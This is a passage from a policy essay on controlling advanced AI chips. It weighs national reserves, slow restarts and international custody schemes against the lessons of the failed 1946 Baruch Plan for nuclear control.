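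Having no reserve would remove this temptation and most fears of a surprise restart. It would also end the ordinary uses of AI chips and rely entirely on stopping violators. A country that hid 16,000 chips would need about two and a half years for the same run. The others would have over two years to stop it after their decision, but if they failed, they might have to rebuild chip factories before they could respond.

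A slow and visible restart looks like the most useful of these designs. It shortens the lead of anyone who breaks out with declared chips and gives others three times as long to intervene, and neither side needs its rival's consent. Like every other design, it requires good intelligence about hidden clusters.

### International custody

An international body could take over the chips instead of leaving each country to guard its own. A more modest version would mainly keep better track of them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that governments could treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with 24-hour tamper-evident cameras in data centres, physical inspections, and detailed records of who owns each chip. The owners would keep their chips, so the reserve would remain national.

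A more ambitious proposal would put most of the computing power used for leading models in a few sites run by an international organisation, which would develop advanced AI and share the results. Over time, member states would regain control of some chips for approved uses, perhaps through quotas based on population and need. A minority of members, about 30 per cent in the proposal's example, could switch the chips off. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people.

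The low threshold is meant to stop a coalition from protecting a dangerous project. With twenty members, however, any six could also switch off the organisation's response to a violator that had hidden chips elsewhere. Concentrating the chips also reverses the advantage that dispersed data centres have over weapons plants, since a few strikes could destroy most of the reserve. This vulnerability is a deliberate part of the proposal, intended as a check on the organisation. One careful project probably poses less risk from AI itself than several hurried ones, but everyone would be exposed to its mistakes.

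Zaidi and Dafoe found that even clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. One obstacle was that the plan called for a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up its bombs, so Washington could have collected the information and then backed out. The Soviet Union countered with a proposal to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which the United States found just as unacceptable.

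Countries negotiating an AI agreement would face the same problem when they moved chips into custody. Suppose one country has a million H100s and another has 200,000. If each hands over 100,000 at a time, the smaller country has none left after two steps, while the larger country still has 800,000. If each hands over a fifth of its original stock at a time, the larger country has five times as many chips as the smaller until the last step. The smaller country could insist that its rival first come down to 200,000, but then the larger country would give up four-fifths of its reserve before seeing whether the smaller country meant to go through with the agreement.

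The conflict between inspection and security was another obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information about Soviet capabilities without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. They expect verification to be harder for AI in some ways, because the technology is already spread throughout the economy and private firms own most of it. They also caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case. It followed a world war, and relations between the powers were far worse then than in 2021, when they wrote.

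The 1946 planners also relied on a technical fix. They expected the international authority to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not possible. Relying on slow network cables could be a similar mistake, because researchers are already looking for ways to train models over slower connections. An agreement that relied on slow cables would need a way to tighten its rules as methods improved, and the countries with the most chips would have to accept those changes in advance.

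Support in Washington for international control was weak partly because officials expected the American monopoly to last for many years. They thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, and its first test in August 1949 surprised most of them. A country that leads in AI could just as easily overestimate its lead and see no need to put its chips under international control. A rival's progress in algorithms would be even harder to detect than a Soviet reactor was.
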